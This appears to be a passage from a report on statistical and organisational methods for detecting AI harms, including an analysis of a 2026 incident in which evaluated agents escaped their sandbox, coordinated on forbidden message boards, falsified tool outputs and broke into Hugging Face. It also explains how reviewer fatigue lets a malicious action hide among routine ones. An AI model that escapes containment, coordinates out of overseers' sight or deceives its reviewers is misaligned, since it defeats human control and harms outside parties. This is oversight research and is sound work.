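where β is a factor that the analyst chooses. With β at 2, a group that makes up 10% of users raises an alert once there is strong evidence that it sends more than 20% of the reports. This resembles the proportional reporting ratio, except that the comparison is with the people who use the system and not with reports about other products.

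Over-representation can mean that the group suffers more harm or that it reports more readily. To separate these, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. Call it ρ for all users and ρ_G for the group. Then

μ / μ⁰ = relative risk × (ρ_G / ρ)

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, a group that exceeds the factor β must have a relative risk of at least β/b. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% (b = 1.25) and the test establishes over-representation by a factor of 1.75, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

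The overall number of users, the average rate of harm and the average chance of a report all cancel out of this formula. The result therefore stays the same if publicity doubles everyone's reporting, but also if a fault doubles everyone's risk, so the method can't detect a system that has become more dangerous for all its users at once.

Dai and colleagues also give a formula for the group's actual rate of harm:

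rate ≥ (β − γ_F) / (γ_T − γ_F)

Here γ_T is the reporting rate among harmed members of the group and γ_F is the rate among unharmed members, each divided by the average reporting rate of all users. In the table above, two uses in a million lead to a report and 20% of harmful events do, so γ_T is 100,000. If there are no false reports and β is 1.5, the rate is at least 1.5 in 100,000. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it requires the probability of reporting, which is usually unknown.

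### The two sequential tests

Reports arrive one at a time, and the analyst wants to check after each one. Dai and colleagues offer two tests for this. The sequential Z-test counts the group's reports and raises an alert when the count after t reports reaches

t × β × μ⁰ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(m × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

where m is the number of groups and α the permitted chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The first term is the count expected at the limit, and the second allows for chance and repeated checking. Setting C to ½ makes the guarantee exact. A smaller value, √(βμ⁰(1 − βμ⁰)), gives faster alerts but a guarantee that holds only approximately, for large numbers of reports.

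Suppose a laboratory follows 29 groups with α at 10% and β at 2, and a new model version handles 10% of its sessions. After 100 reports, the exact version of the test flags the new model if at least 43 reports concern it, while the approximate version requires at least 39.

The betting test treats each report as a wager against the assumption that the group is within the limit. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth changes by

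ln(1 + λ × (x − βμ⁰))

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the software adjusts using earlier reports. An alert follows when the total reaches

ln(m / α)

which limits the chance of any false flag to α by Ville's inequality, as in the e-processes described earlier. With 29 groups and α at 10%, the threshold is ln 290, or about 5.7.

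If the new model accounts for half the reports, the best permitted bet gains about 0.18 per report and reaches the threshold after about 31 reports. If it accounts for 30%, reaching the threshold takes about 200 reports, because that share is much closer to the limit of 20%. Watching many groups requires relatively few additional reports. With half the reports about the new model, the test would need about 13 reports for a single group and 39 for 115 groups. The real test takes somewhat longer because it has to estimate how much to bet.

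Dai and colleagues ran the tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they had arrived in 2021. They divided the vaccinated population into 29 groups by age and sex and set α at 0.1. In every test, men aged 18 to 29, who do have an elevated risk, were the first group to trigger an alert.

| β | Approximate Z-test | Betting test | Exact Z-test |
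|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 reports (22 February) | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) |
| 3 | 70 (30 March) | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) |

The result is impressive for so few reports, but the researchers already knew which illness to look for. They also had to estimate what share of vaccinated people belonged to each group by multiplying the share in that age range by the share of that sex. A developer would need similar figures about its users, and the mix of users can change within weeks of a release.

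### A group that reports more readily

Suppose the new model is no more harmful than the old one, but its first users are enthusiasts who are twice as likely as other users to report a problem. They make up 10% of users and send 18% of the reports. With β at 1.5, the limit is 15%, so the betting test will eventually flag them, after roughly 1,500 reports if there are 29 groups. Collecting more reports makes this mistake more likely, because the group really is over-represented in the reports.

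The group's true b is about 1.8, so β/b is 0.8 and the alert is no evidence of extra harm. An analyst who assumed that b was at most 1.25 would wrongly conclude that the new model was at least 20% more harmful than average. Underreporting is worse for the people affected. If a group suffers twice as much harm as other users but is half as likely to report it, its share of reports equals its share of users and the test never raises an alert.

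Dai and colleagues tested the assumption with US mortgage records from 2019, where they could calculate the true rates. They defined the harm as being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. They simulated complaints from refused applicants in 115 groups and varied who complained. The table shows the number of reports before the first alert and the true relative risk of the group flagged, with β at 1.6 and results averaged over 100 random orderings.

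| Who complains most | Approximate Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 886 reports, risk 1.68 | 4,157 reports, risk 1.82 |
| Everyone refused complains | 586 reports, risk 1.69 | 2,714 reports, risk 1.75 |
| Applicants with the worst finances | 271 reports, risk 1.05 | 1,688 reports, risk 1.71 |

In the bottom row, most complaints come from people who didn't suffer the harm, and one group's b is 2.7. The approximate Z-test raised its alert soonest there and flagged groups with almost no excess risk (a relative risk of 1.05). That figure may be a fluke, since the same test flagged groups with relative risks of 1.47 at β = 1.4 and 1.58 at β = 1.8. The betting test held up well, but the theory doesn't guarantee this, because with b at 2.7, a β of 1.6 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.6.

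A sensible precaution is to calculate how large b, the users' readiness to complain relative to the average, would have to be to account for an alert by itself. If a version receives four times as many complaints as expected, its users would have to be four times as ready to complain as average. The laboratory could check this by looking at how often the same users reported problems with the previous version.

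### Collecting reports about one system

Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude collections such as the AI Incident Database from their method, which needs many reports of individual experiences with one system. Entries in these collections are news events about any AI system, so there is no defined population of users to compare them with.

Dai and colleagues' 2026 paper uses the term "aggregated individual reporting" for schemes in which people who use a system, or are affected by it, report their own experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate the system, and certain results lead to action, such as returning to an earlier version. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' corrections to the appointment notes an AI tool writes, and discover that the tool makes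 mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI systems.

Users' posts on social media helped expose GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI hadn't identified as a problem before release. But the flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots. Posts about a fault that affected only a few users, or that was dull to read about, might not have spread. A reporting form inside the product would make reporting easier for everyone, although some groups would probably still use it more than others.

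### From counts to phases

Abraham and colleagues try to correct the news-based records for reporting delay, exposure and publicity. They start with delay, because an incident may enter the database long after it happens. If 60% of incidents normally appear within two months, six recorded incidents from two months ago suggest that about ten occurred. They then divide this estimate by a measure of exposure and use a measure of media interest to remove the effect of publicity.

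Each month in the corrected series falls into one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. A test of this method on self-driving cars used 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database over 128 months, from July 2014 to February 2025.

| Phase | Meaning | Share of months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents | 57% |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | 0% |
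| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | 13% |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate | 10% |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate and less severe harm | 20% |
| Rare, mitigated | Few incidents, with controls working | 0% |

The data are very thin for six categories. More than half the months have no recorded incidents, and incidents take an average of 170 days to appear, so a month that looks quiet may gain incidents half a year later. The exposure figures, from California's records of autonomous miles driven, cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so the phases for earlier years are based on raw counts. The published rules also overlap, since a month with low but rising risk meets the criteria for both rare occurrence and rapid expansion.

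California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which gave Abraham and colleagues a rare chance to check the news-based series against mandatory reports. Over the 85 months they compared, the correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it to at most 0.199. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.062. An algorithm for detecting abrupt changes found five in the collision reports and three in the news-based series, with only two in common.

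Part of the disagreement was inevitable because the news-based record was empty in 46 of the 85 months, while every month had at least one collision. The phases could therefore match in only 39 months. The sources also cover different events, since many reportable collisions are too minor to interest a journalist. A database of serious accidents could be accurate and still correlate poorly with a list of all collisions. But the news-based series was close to useless for monitoring the overall collision rate.

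Raw incident counts were flat, but incidents per million miles drifted down. A real decline would mean that the cars were becoming safer, but chance could easily have produced one this large (p = 0.27). The result is a reason to collect mileage data, but not yet evidence of improvement.

The deepfake analysis covered 296 incidents, with no mandatory reports to check the results against. It measured exposure by how many users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had bookmarked eight deepfake tools. The exposure-adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas raw counts surged only in 2023. This finding held across many changes to the model's settings, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a particular choice of settings. But bookmarks may be a poor measure of the actual use of deepfakes, and changing the settings would not reveal that.

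### Expert panels or fixed rules?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert panels should declare which phase a harm is in, using the statistics as one input, rather than letting a count that crosses a threshold decide automatically. Such declarations can be very influential. After a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian reported within days that a "study" had found such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

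The California comparison is good evidence against automatic triggers based on news counts, but the evidence that a panel would do better is much weaker. To show what experts could achieve, Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving reports themselves and picked three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the first by its rival Cruise in 2022, and the 2023 accident that led Cruise to leave the market. All three mark changes in how many cars were on the road, and the researchers acknowledge that these are not changes in underlying risk. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which largely rules out in advance the kind of change a safety monitor most needs to find.

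Fixed rules have advantages over expert panels. A regulator can publish a rule before anyone knows whom it will affect, which makes it harder for a company to dispute an alert and less likely that one week of dramatic news will trigger one. A rule also takes little effort to apply every week, while experts are scarce and, judging by MIT's pilot, may disagree about how serious an incident was. But if nobody knows how many people were exposed, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the incident rate will also raise an alarm when the number of users doubles.

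The choice between a fixed rule and a panel should therefore depend on the data. Where companies must report both incidents and exposure, as with self-driving cars in California, a fixed rule on collisions per million miles is probably better. For news-based counts, a fixed rule can still decide when to convene the panel, for example when reports have doubled and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The panel would then estimate separately how much exposure, the true rate and reporting had changed. It should also be allowed to say that it doesn't know. *A pragmatic classification framework* leaves a trend unclassified if experts can't agree, or if their plausible range for the harm or the exposure spans more than a factor of 100.

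## What happens after an alert: investigation as a second imperfect test

Most calculations so far assume that investigators recognise every true precursor they read. But they miss some, because the transcript is long, the decisive evidence is on another system, or the behaviour has a plausible innocent explanation. An investigation is therefore a second test, with its own sensitivity and false-positive rate.

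Let s be the monitor's sensitivity and r the share of flagged precursors that investigators recognise. A precursor has to get through both stages, so

overall sensitivity = s × r

At the stricter threshold in the running example, the monitor flags six of the ten weekly precursors. If investigators recognise 80% of those, the laboratory finds 4.8 of the ten, an overall sensitivity of 48%. Lowering the threshold can raise s but not r. Even if the monitor flagged all ten and the staff had time to read every alert, they would still miss two. They might well miss more, since a precursor with a low score may also look harmless to a person.

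### Quick reviews or deep ones

Suppose each of the laboratory's 200 investigations takes two hours, so the team has 400 hours a week to spend on a few alerts or on many. The recognition rates in this table and the figure of three precursors among the top 50 alerts are invented.

| Time per alert | Alerts reviewed | Precursors among them | Share recognised | Precursors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
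| 8 hours | 50 | 3 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 2 hours | 196 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 24 minutes | 1,009 | 9 | 40% | 3.6 |

The looser threshold flags half as many precursors again as the stricter one, and the laboratory still finds fewer. Quick reviews come out ahead only if

r (quick) / r (deep) > s (strict) / s (loose)

which here means recognising at least two-thirds as many of the flagged precursors as a two-hour review does, or 53%. Quick reviews also produce more false findings. If a 24-minute review wrongly condemns 1% of harmless sessions, about ten of the laboratory's 14 weekly "finds" are mistakes.

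Combining quick screening with full investigation can find more precursors than any option in the table. Suppose staff screen all 1,009 alerts for six minutes each, which takes about 100 hours, and keep 90% of the true alerts and 14% of the false ones. About 148 alerts remain, few enough to investigate for two hours each, and the laboratory finds 6.5 precursors. But screening also discards some true alerts. If it keeps fewer than two-thirds of them, the laboratory would find more precursors by using the stricter threshold without screening.

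The laboratory can measure r with the planted cases described earlier. If investigators recognise 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The laboratory can also reopen a random sample of closed alerts and give each to a different investigator with more time. At the stricter threshold, about 1.2 of the 191 alerts that staff close each week are precursors they failed to recognise. Reopening 20 closed alerts a week would find one of these about every eight weeks, if the second investigator recognises it. Randomly auditing 20 unflagged sessions a week would take 96 years to find one of the ten precursors, so reopening closed alerts is a far better use of the same time.

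### How a full queue delays the response

By the time an investigator recognises a precursor, the damage may already have happened. The simplest model of a queue, known as M/M/1, shows how the wait depends on the threshold. It treats the team as one investigator who is always on duty, with alerts arriving at random and investigations varying randomly in length. If the team can complete μ investigations a week and λ alerts arrive, the average time from an alert to the end of its investigation is

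1 / (μ − λ) weeks

With a capacity of 200 a week, this gives:

| Alerts a week | Share of capacity | Average time to finish | Average number of open alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80% | 4 hours | 4 |
| 190 | 95% | 17 hours | 19 |
| 196 | 98% | 42 hours | 49 |
| 198 | 99% | 3.5 days | 99 |

Going from 160 alerts a week to 198 adds about a quarter to the workload and makes the average delay 20 times as long. Alerts bunch together by chance, and a team with little slack takes a long time to clear each bunch because it can't work ahead in quiet spells. At 200 alerts a week or more, the backlog grows without limit.

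The capacity rule uses the whole budget, so it produces long waits. At the stricter threshold, the laboratory gets 196 alerts a week, with an average delay of 42 hours. Raising the threshold until only 160 arrive cuts the delay to about four hours but drops the 36 lowest-scoring alerts, which on the earlier estimates contain between 0.1 and 1.1 precursors a week. This is a good trade if a fast response prevents most of the damage, but not if the main purpose is to learn about a model before its next release, when a two-day delay hardly matters.

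Another remedy is to investigate urgent alerts first. If 20 of the 196 weekly alerts are urgent and the team interrupts other work to handle them, it finishes them just under an hour after they arrive, on average, while the average for the others rises only from 42 hours to 47. This works only if the monitor labels urgent alerts correctly.

Real delays are often longer than the model predicts. One faulty release can trigger hundreds of alerts in an afternoon, and many teams don't work nights or weekends.

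### Overloaded reviewers

The queue model also assumes that investigators are as careful with the last case of the week as with the first. In hospitals, "alarm fatigue" means that staff hear so many false alarms that they respond slowly or stop responding. Security teams seem to have the same problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which analysts missed attacks and suffered "escalation fatigue" as alerts increased and the context stayed incomplete. The drug-safety reviewers described earlier also missed true duplicates after seeing too many false ones.

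*Oversight Has a Capacity* models how caseload affects the reliability of a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of cases, called the reviewer's capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore 50% reliable by the 50th case. The simulation compared different thresholds for sending actions to the reviewer.

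| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse than the best setting in all three cases. However, no people took part, and the result follows directly from the assumed decline in reliability. The study presents the result as a reason to run an experiment with real reviewers. Until then, the table is a warning about the direction of the effect but can't support a staffing plan.

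If reviewers do tire in this way, an attacker can exploit it by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, 50 routine actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval when the policy sent 88% of routine actions for review. When the policy sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 routine actions to have any chance.

Lowering the threshold raises s but, through fatigue, reduces r, so the product s × r could fall. A laboratory could then find fewer precursors even if its staff had enough hours to open every alert.

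### Can software do the investigating?

Tsegai and colleagues tested whether AI agents could take over the first review of security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack, then gave the agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents had to search the logs for evidence and decide whether to close each alert or pass it to a person. Across five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, the agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

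The agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches found no records of surrounding activity, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that that particular search found nothing. Asking agents to check their own conclusions introduced more errors than it fixed. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though no one may look at a closed alert again.

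The researchers then designed a system, AIDA, to address these weaknesses. One agent gathers evidence and makes a decision, a second challenges that decision in a separate context, and a third settles the disagreement. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. The published figures imply that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

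In the running example, the best of the five ordinary approaches would keep 5.4 of the nine true alerts at the looser threshold, fewer than the six that the stricter threshold provides without screening. AIDA would keep 8.7 and pass on about 12 false ones, leaving people with 21 cases. The laboratory could then lower the threshold until the monitor raised 10,000 alerts a week, 50 times its capacity of 200 investigations, and its staff would still have only about 130 to investigate.

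But AIDA's results probably won't carry over. In the benchmark, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, which is better than AIDA did. Only two alerts came from the attacker trying to gain higher privileges, which is probably the most dangerous stage. The benchmark is good evidence that ordinary agents close alerts too readily, but much weaker evidence that a redesigned agent would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

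AI agents have also helped investigate a real incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI agents to read the transcripts.

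Those agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept a suspect agent's own view of its behaviour. A search for transcripts with falsified tool outputs found 96 but missed several cases. The researchers could not rule out deception, because they used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

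Automated investigation also costs money. The researchers used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 a transcript. At that price, reviewing all 1,009 alerts in the running example would cost about $300,000 a week, compared with $100,000 for the 200 human investigations. Most transcripts are much shorter than the researchers' were, so a routine review should cost far less.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

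The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI's August technical report gives this sequence of alerts and decisions.

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were unaware of the board |
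| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded an internal service | Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control, took the service offline and blocked the known weakness |
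| 7 July | None reported | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Responders investigated and began stopping the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI reports no alert between 7 and 19 July, although METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board between 8 and 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems. Staff linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

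METR's account agrees with OpenAI's on the outage of 4 July, the investigation on 5 July and the restart on 7 July. It also describes a transcript from 26 June in which an agent discovers a message board, which supports the claim that a board existed before the port-sweep alert. But OpenAI's response was outside the scope of the researchers' work, and they saw only that one transcript from before 6 July. Almost all the evidence about who knew what, and why they acted as they did, comes from OpenAI.

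### Three kinds of failure

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one need different remedies. There is also a third kind of failure between these two, in which nobody connects separate signs.

A lower alert threshold would have made no difference on 27 June or 5 July, because an alert went off each time and people investigated it. Neither account suggests that these alerts were lost in a crowded queue. Detection failed later, between 8 and 18 July, because of missing coverage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that monitors read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in "a significant majority" of internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Those monitors therefore had zero sensitivity for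 the ExploitGym runs at any threshold.

OpenAI's earlier monitoring produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, or about 46 a week, which is a small number for a large company to investigate. But the alerts came from coding sessions, so they gave no information about what agents were doing in hacking tests.

Some employees may have noticed the gap. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two of them had emailed executives about inadequate monitoring during tests. The employees say the company added no safeguards, and that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly.

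The failure to link the signs is clearest on 5 July. By then one team had seen a message board in May and responders had found one in June, but the people leading the July response did not know about it. Suppose the odds of a serious incident start at 1 to 1,000 and each of the three signs multiplies them by ten. Somebody who knows about only one sign sees odds of 1 to 100 and may reasonably carry on, while knowing about all three would bring the odds to even. The signs were related, so multiplying them overstates the danger, but a much smaller increase could still justify a pause. A simple remedy is to keep one case file for each evaluation and each shared service, so that whoever investigates an alert sees earlier alerts.

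On 27 June the problem was escalation. Responders had correctly worked out that agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and the run continued. The formula for overall sensitivity therefore needs one more factor:

chance of an effective response = s × r × e

where e is the chance that the organisation acts once its investigators understand what they have found. With s at 60%, r at 80% and e at 50%, only 24% of precursors lead to action.

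The response on 5 July was stronger but too narrow. Staff treated the event as a software flaw and fixed it within two days, but they did not find out why agents kept trying to get around the restrictions. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet.

### Judging the decisions without hindsight

Outsiders can easily judge the staff on duty on 27 June unfairly. ExploitGym asks models to hack software, so a port sweep is less surprising during that test than it would be elsewhere. OpenAI's report describes the alerts that came before a breach but leaves out similar alerts that weren't followed by one, which makes the important ones look more obvious than they were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, also complains that the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the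 on-call staff misjudged the risk, lacked the authority to stop the run, or had a good reason to let it continue.

A fairer test is to find a rule that would have stopped the run using only what the responders knew at the time, then check how many harmless runs it would also have stopped. The responders already knew that agents were communicating through a forbidden channel. A rule that halted any test for that reason would probably interrupt much less work than one that halted every hacking test after a port sweep, which might be too disruptive. If a pause costs $50,000 and a breach would cost $50 million (both figures are invented), then under the cost rule a pause is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing the breach.

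The decision of 27 June looks doubtful by this test, and the restart on 7 July looks worse, because by then staff had confirmed an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its blog post says they "should have".

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from new runs launched after the restart. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to keep this whole type of evaluation on hold until it understood the agents' behaviour, which is a much bigger step than stopping one run.

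### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since changed all three stages. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires layered monitoring, from activation probes up to automated investigators, for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

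The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Under the new rule, if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Before this rule, on 27 June, the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it.

A response this fast requires a separate arrangement. In the queue model, the average investigation finishes within 30 minutes only if the team can handle 336 more investigations a week than it receives, which exceeds the running example's entire budget. A laboratory can do this only for a small number of alerts, with people on call who spend most of their time waiting. Pausing the agents first also helps, because the full investigation can then take days without giving them more time to act. At Hugging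 Face, the agents went from running code in one part of the system to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The number of pages the on-call teams will receive is uncertain. Five months of coding sessions produced no top-level alerts, which suggests very few pages, but the new system also covers hacking tests, where agents are supposed to behave like attackers.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI used what it learned from reviewing the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the incident may have helped shape the monitors it was then used to judge. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and a sufficiently sensitive monitor would have caught almost anything.

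OpenAI is writing an escalation plan that lists which behaviours require a response at each severity level. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so it would cover what staff saw in May and June. The plan also specifies which teams must take part and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This should raise e if people follow the plan even when it delays a release.

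Weekend cover may matter too. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. That could be a coincidence, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages somebody within minutes "any day of the week".

OpenAI's eventual goal is for software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that oversight of systems with many agents can become overloaded before people can intervene. Automatic shutdown is one answer to this danger, but it removes the second test, so at the running example's looser threshold it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions a week. An automatic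 shutdown therefore needs a much higher threshold than an alert that a person will read.

OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. If some of these probes continued past the alert, they could test the whole process from detection to response. For example, a laboratory could stage a forbidden message board during an ordinary evaluation without telling anyone on call, then record how long it takes someone to pause the run.

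## Which near misses should be reported, and to whom

An agent breaks out of its sandbox, a firewall stops it from reaching the internet, and staff work out the next day what happened. Nobody outside the laboratory was harmed. The staff still have to decide whether to tell anyone, and a regulator who receives hundreds of such reports has to decide which to investigate. Both need a way to score an event whose worst outcome didn't happen.

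### How nuclear regulators score near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme's analysts estimate how likely an event at a nuclear plant was to damage the reactor core.

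NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the disturbance and any equipment out of action)

If equipment was out of action but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability over the whole time that it lasted:

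ΔCDP = P(core damage with the fault) − P(core damage without it)

If both apply, they use the higher figure. The cut-offs below also appear on the NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which the agency last reviewed in July 2025.

| Probability of core damage | Name | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in a million | Precursor | The plant's operator reviews the analysis |
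| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | The NRC tracks the trend separately |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | The NRC reports it to Congress |

The lowest cut-off for disturbances is higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the queue. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 didn't count as a precursor because its CCDP was 6 in a million, below Waterford's cut-off of 18 in a million.

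An event can score high even if the core was never damaged. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant had a leaking and degraded reactor vessel head, among other faults, and the NRC put the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. The highest score came from a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which workers got through with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment. The method assumes the repairs could easily have failed.

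The programme needs few analysts because an initial check removes most reports. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 event reports from plants in 2024. The initial check, against qualitative criteria, removed 141, and analysts studied the other 24. Eight of those reports described a total of nine precursors, because one report covered two reactors. An inspection identified a tenth precursor, for which the plant had not filed a report.

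Over the decade to 2024, the programme found 74 precursors, two of which made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, those two were each about 67 times as dangerous as one of the other 72. A simple count would have given all 74 the same weight.

### Scoring a contained sandbox escape

An AI version would first need an agreed bad outcome to replace core damage. For a sandbox escape, this might be an attack by the agent that causes $100 million (an invented figure) of damage outside the laboratory. Analysts would then list what still had to go wrong before that outcome occurred, and estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened.

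| What still had to go wrong | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets past the firewall | 10% | 50% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 20% | 80% |
| It breaks into an outside system | 10% | 50% |
| The break-in causes $100 million of damage | 0.1% | 1% |
| All four | 2 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |

Both columns look reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of 1,000. Under the NRC's cut-offs, the escape is either barely a precursor or serious enough to report to Congress.

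Nuclear analysts disagree less because they have a risk model of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Unlike a pump, an agent can also look for a way around the next safety device. An agent that has defeated one barrier has shown some of the skill it needs to defeat the next, so multiplying the barriers' ordinary failure rates underestimates the chance that all of them fail. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within days of a fix, which favours the pessimistic column for the first step. But one breach isn't enough to estimate a frequency, and the next model may behave differently.

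Analysts can't yet defend a cut-off of one in a million, but a rough score can still help them decide what to read first. If they overestimate every event by the same factor, the order of the queue stays the same. For a rough score, they could count the barriers that remained and note which of them the agent had already beaten in another form.

The ΔCDP formula suits a fault that no agent has exploited. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a firewall was misconfigured during 1,000 test runs. If an agent would try to escape in one run in 10,000, and one attempt in 100 would end in serious damage, the fault created a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious damage. There is a 90% chance that no agent tried to escape, so a rule that requires a report only after an escape would probably miss the fault.

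The NRC's practice with overlapping faults is also worth copying. Its analysts search up to a year of other reports from the same plant for equipment that was out of action at the same time, and they score the faults together. A similar search at OpenAI would have connected the message boards of May and June with the compromised service in July.

### What the law requires

Binding rules on AI incidents mostly apply only after serious harm. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. A developer has two days to report disruption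 of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

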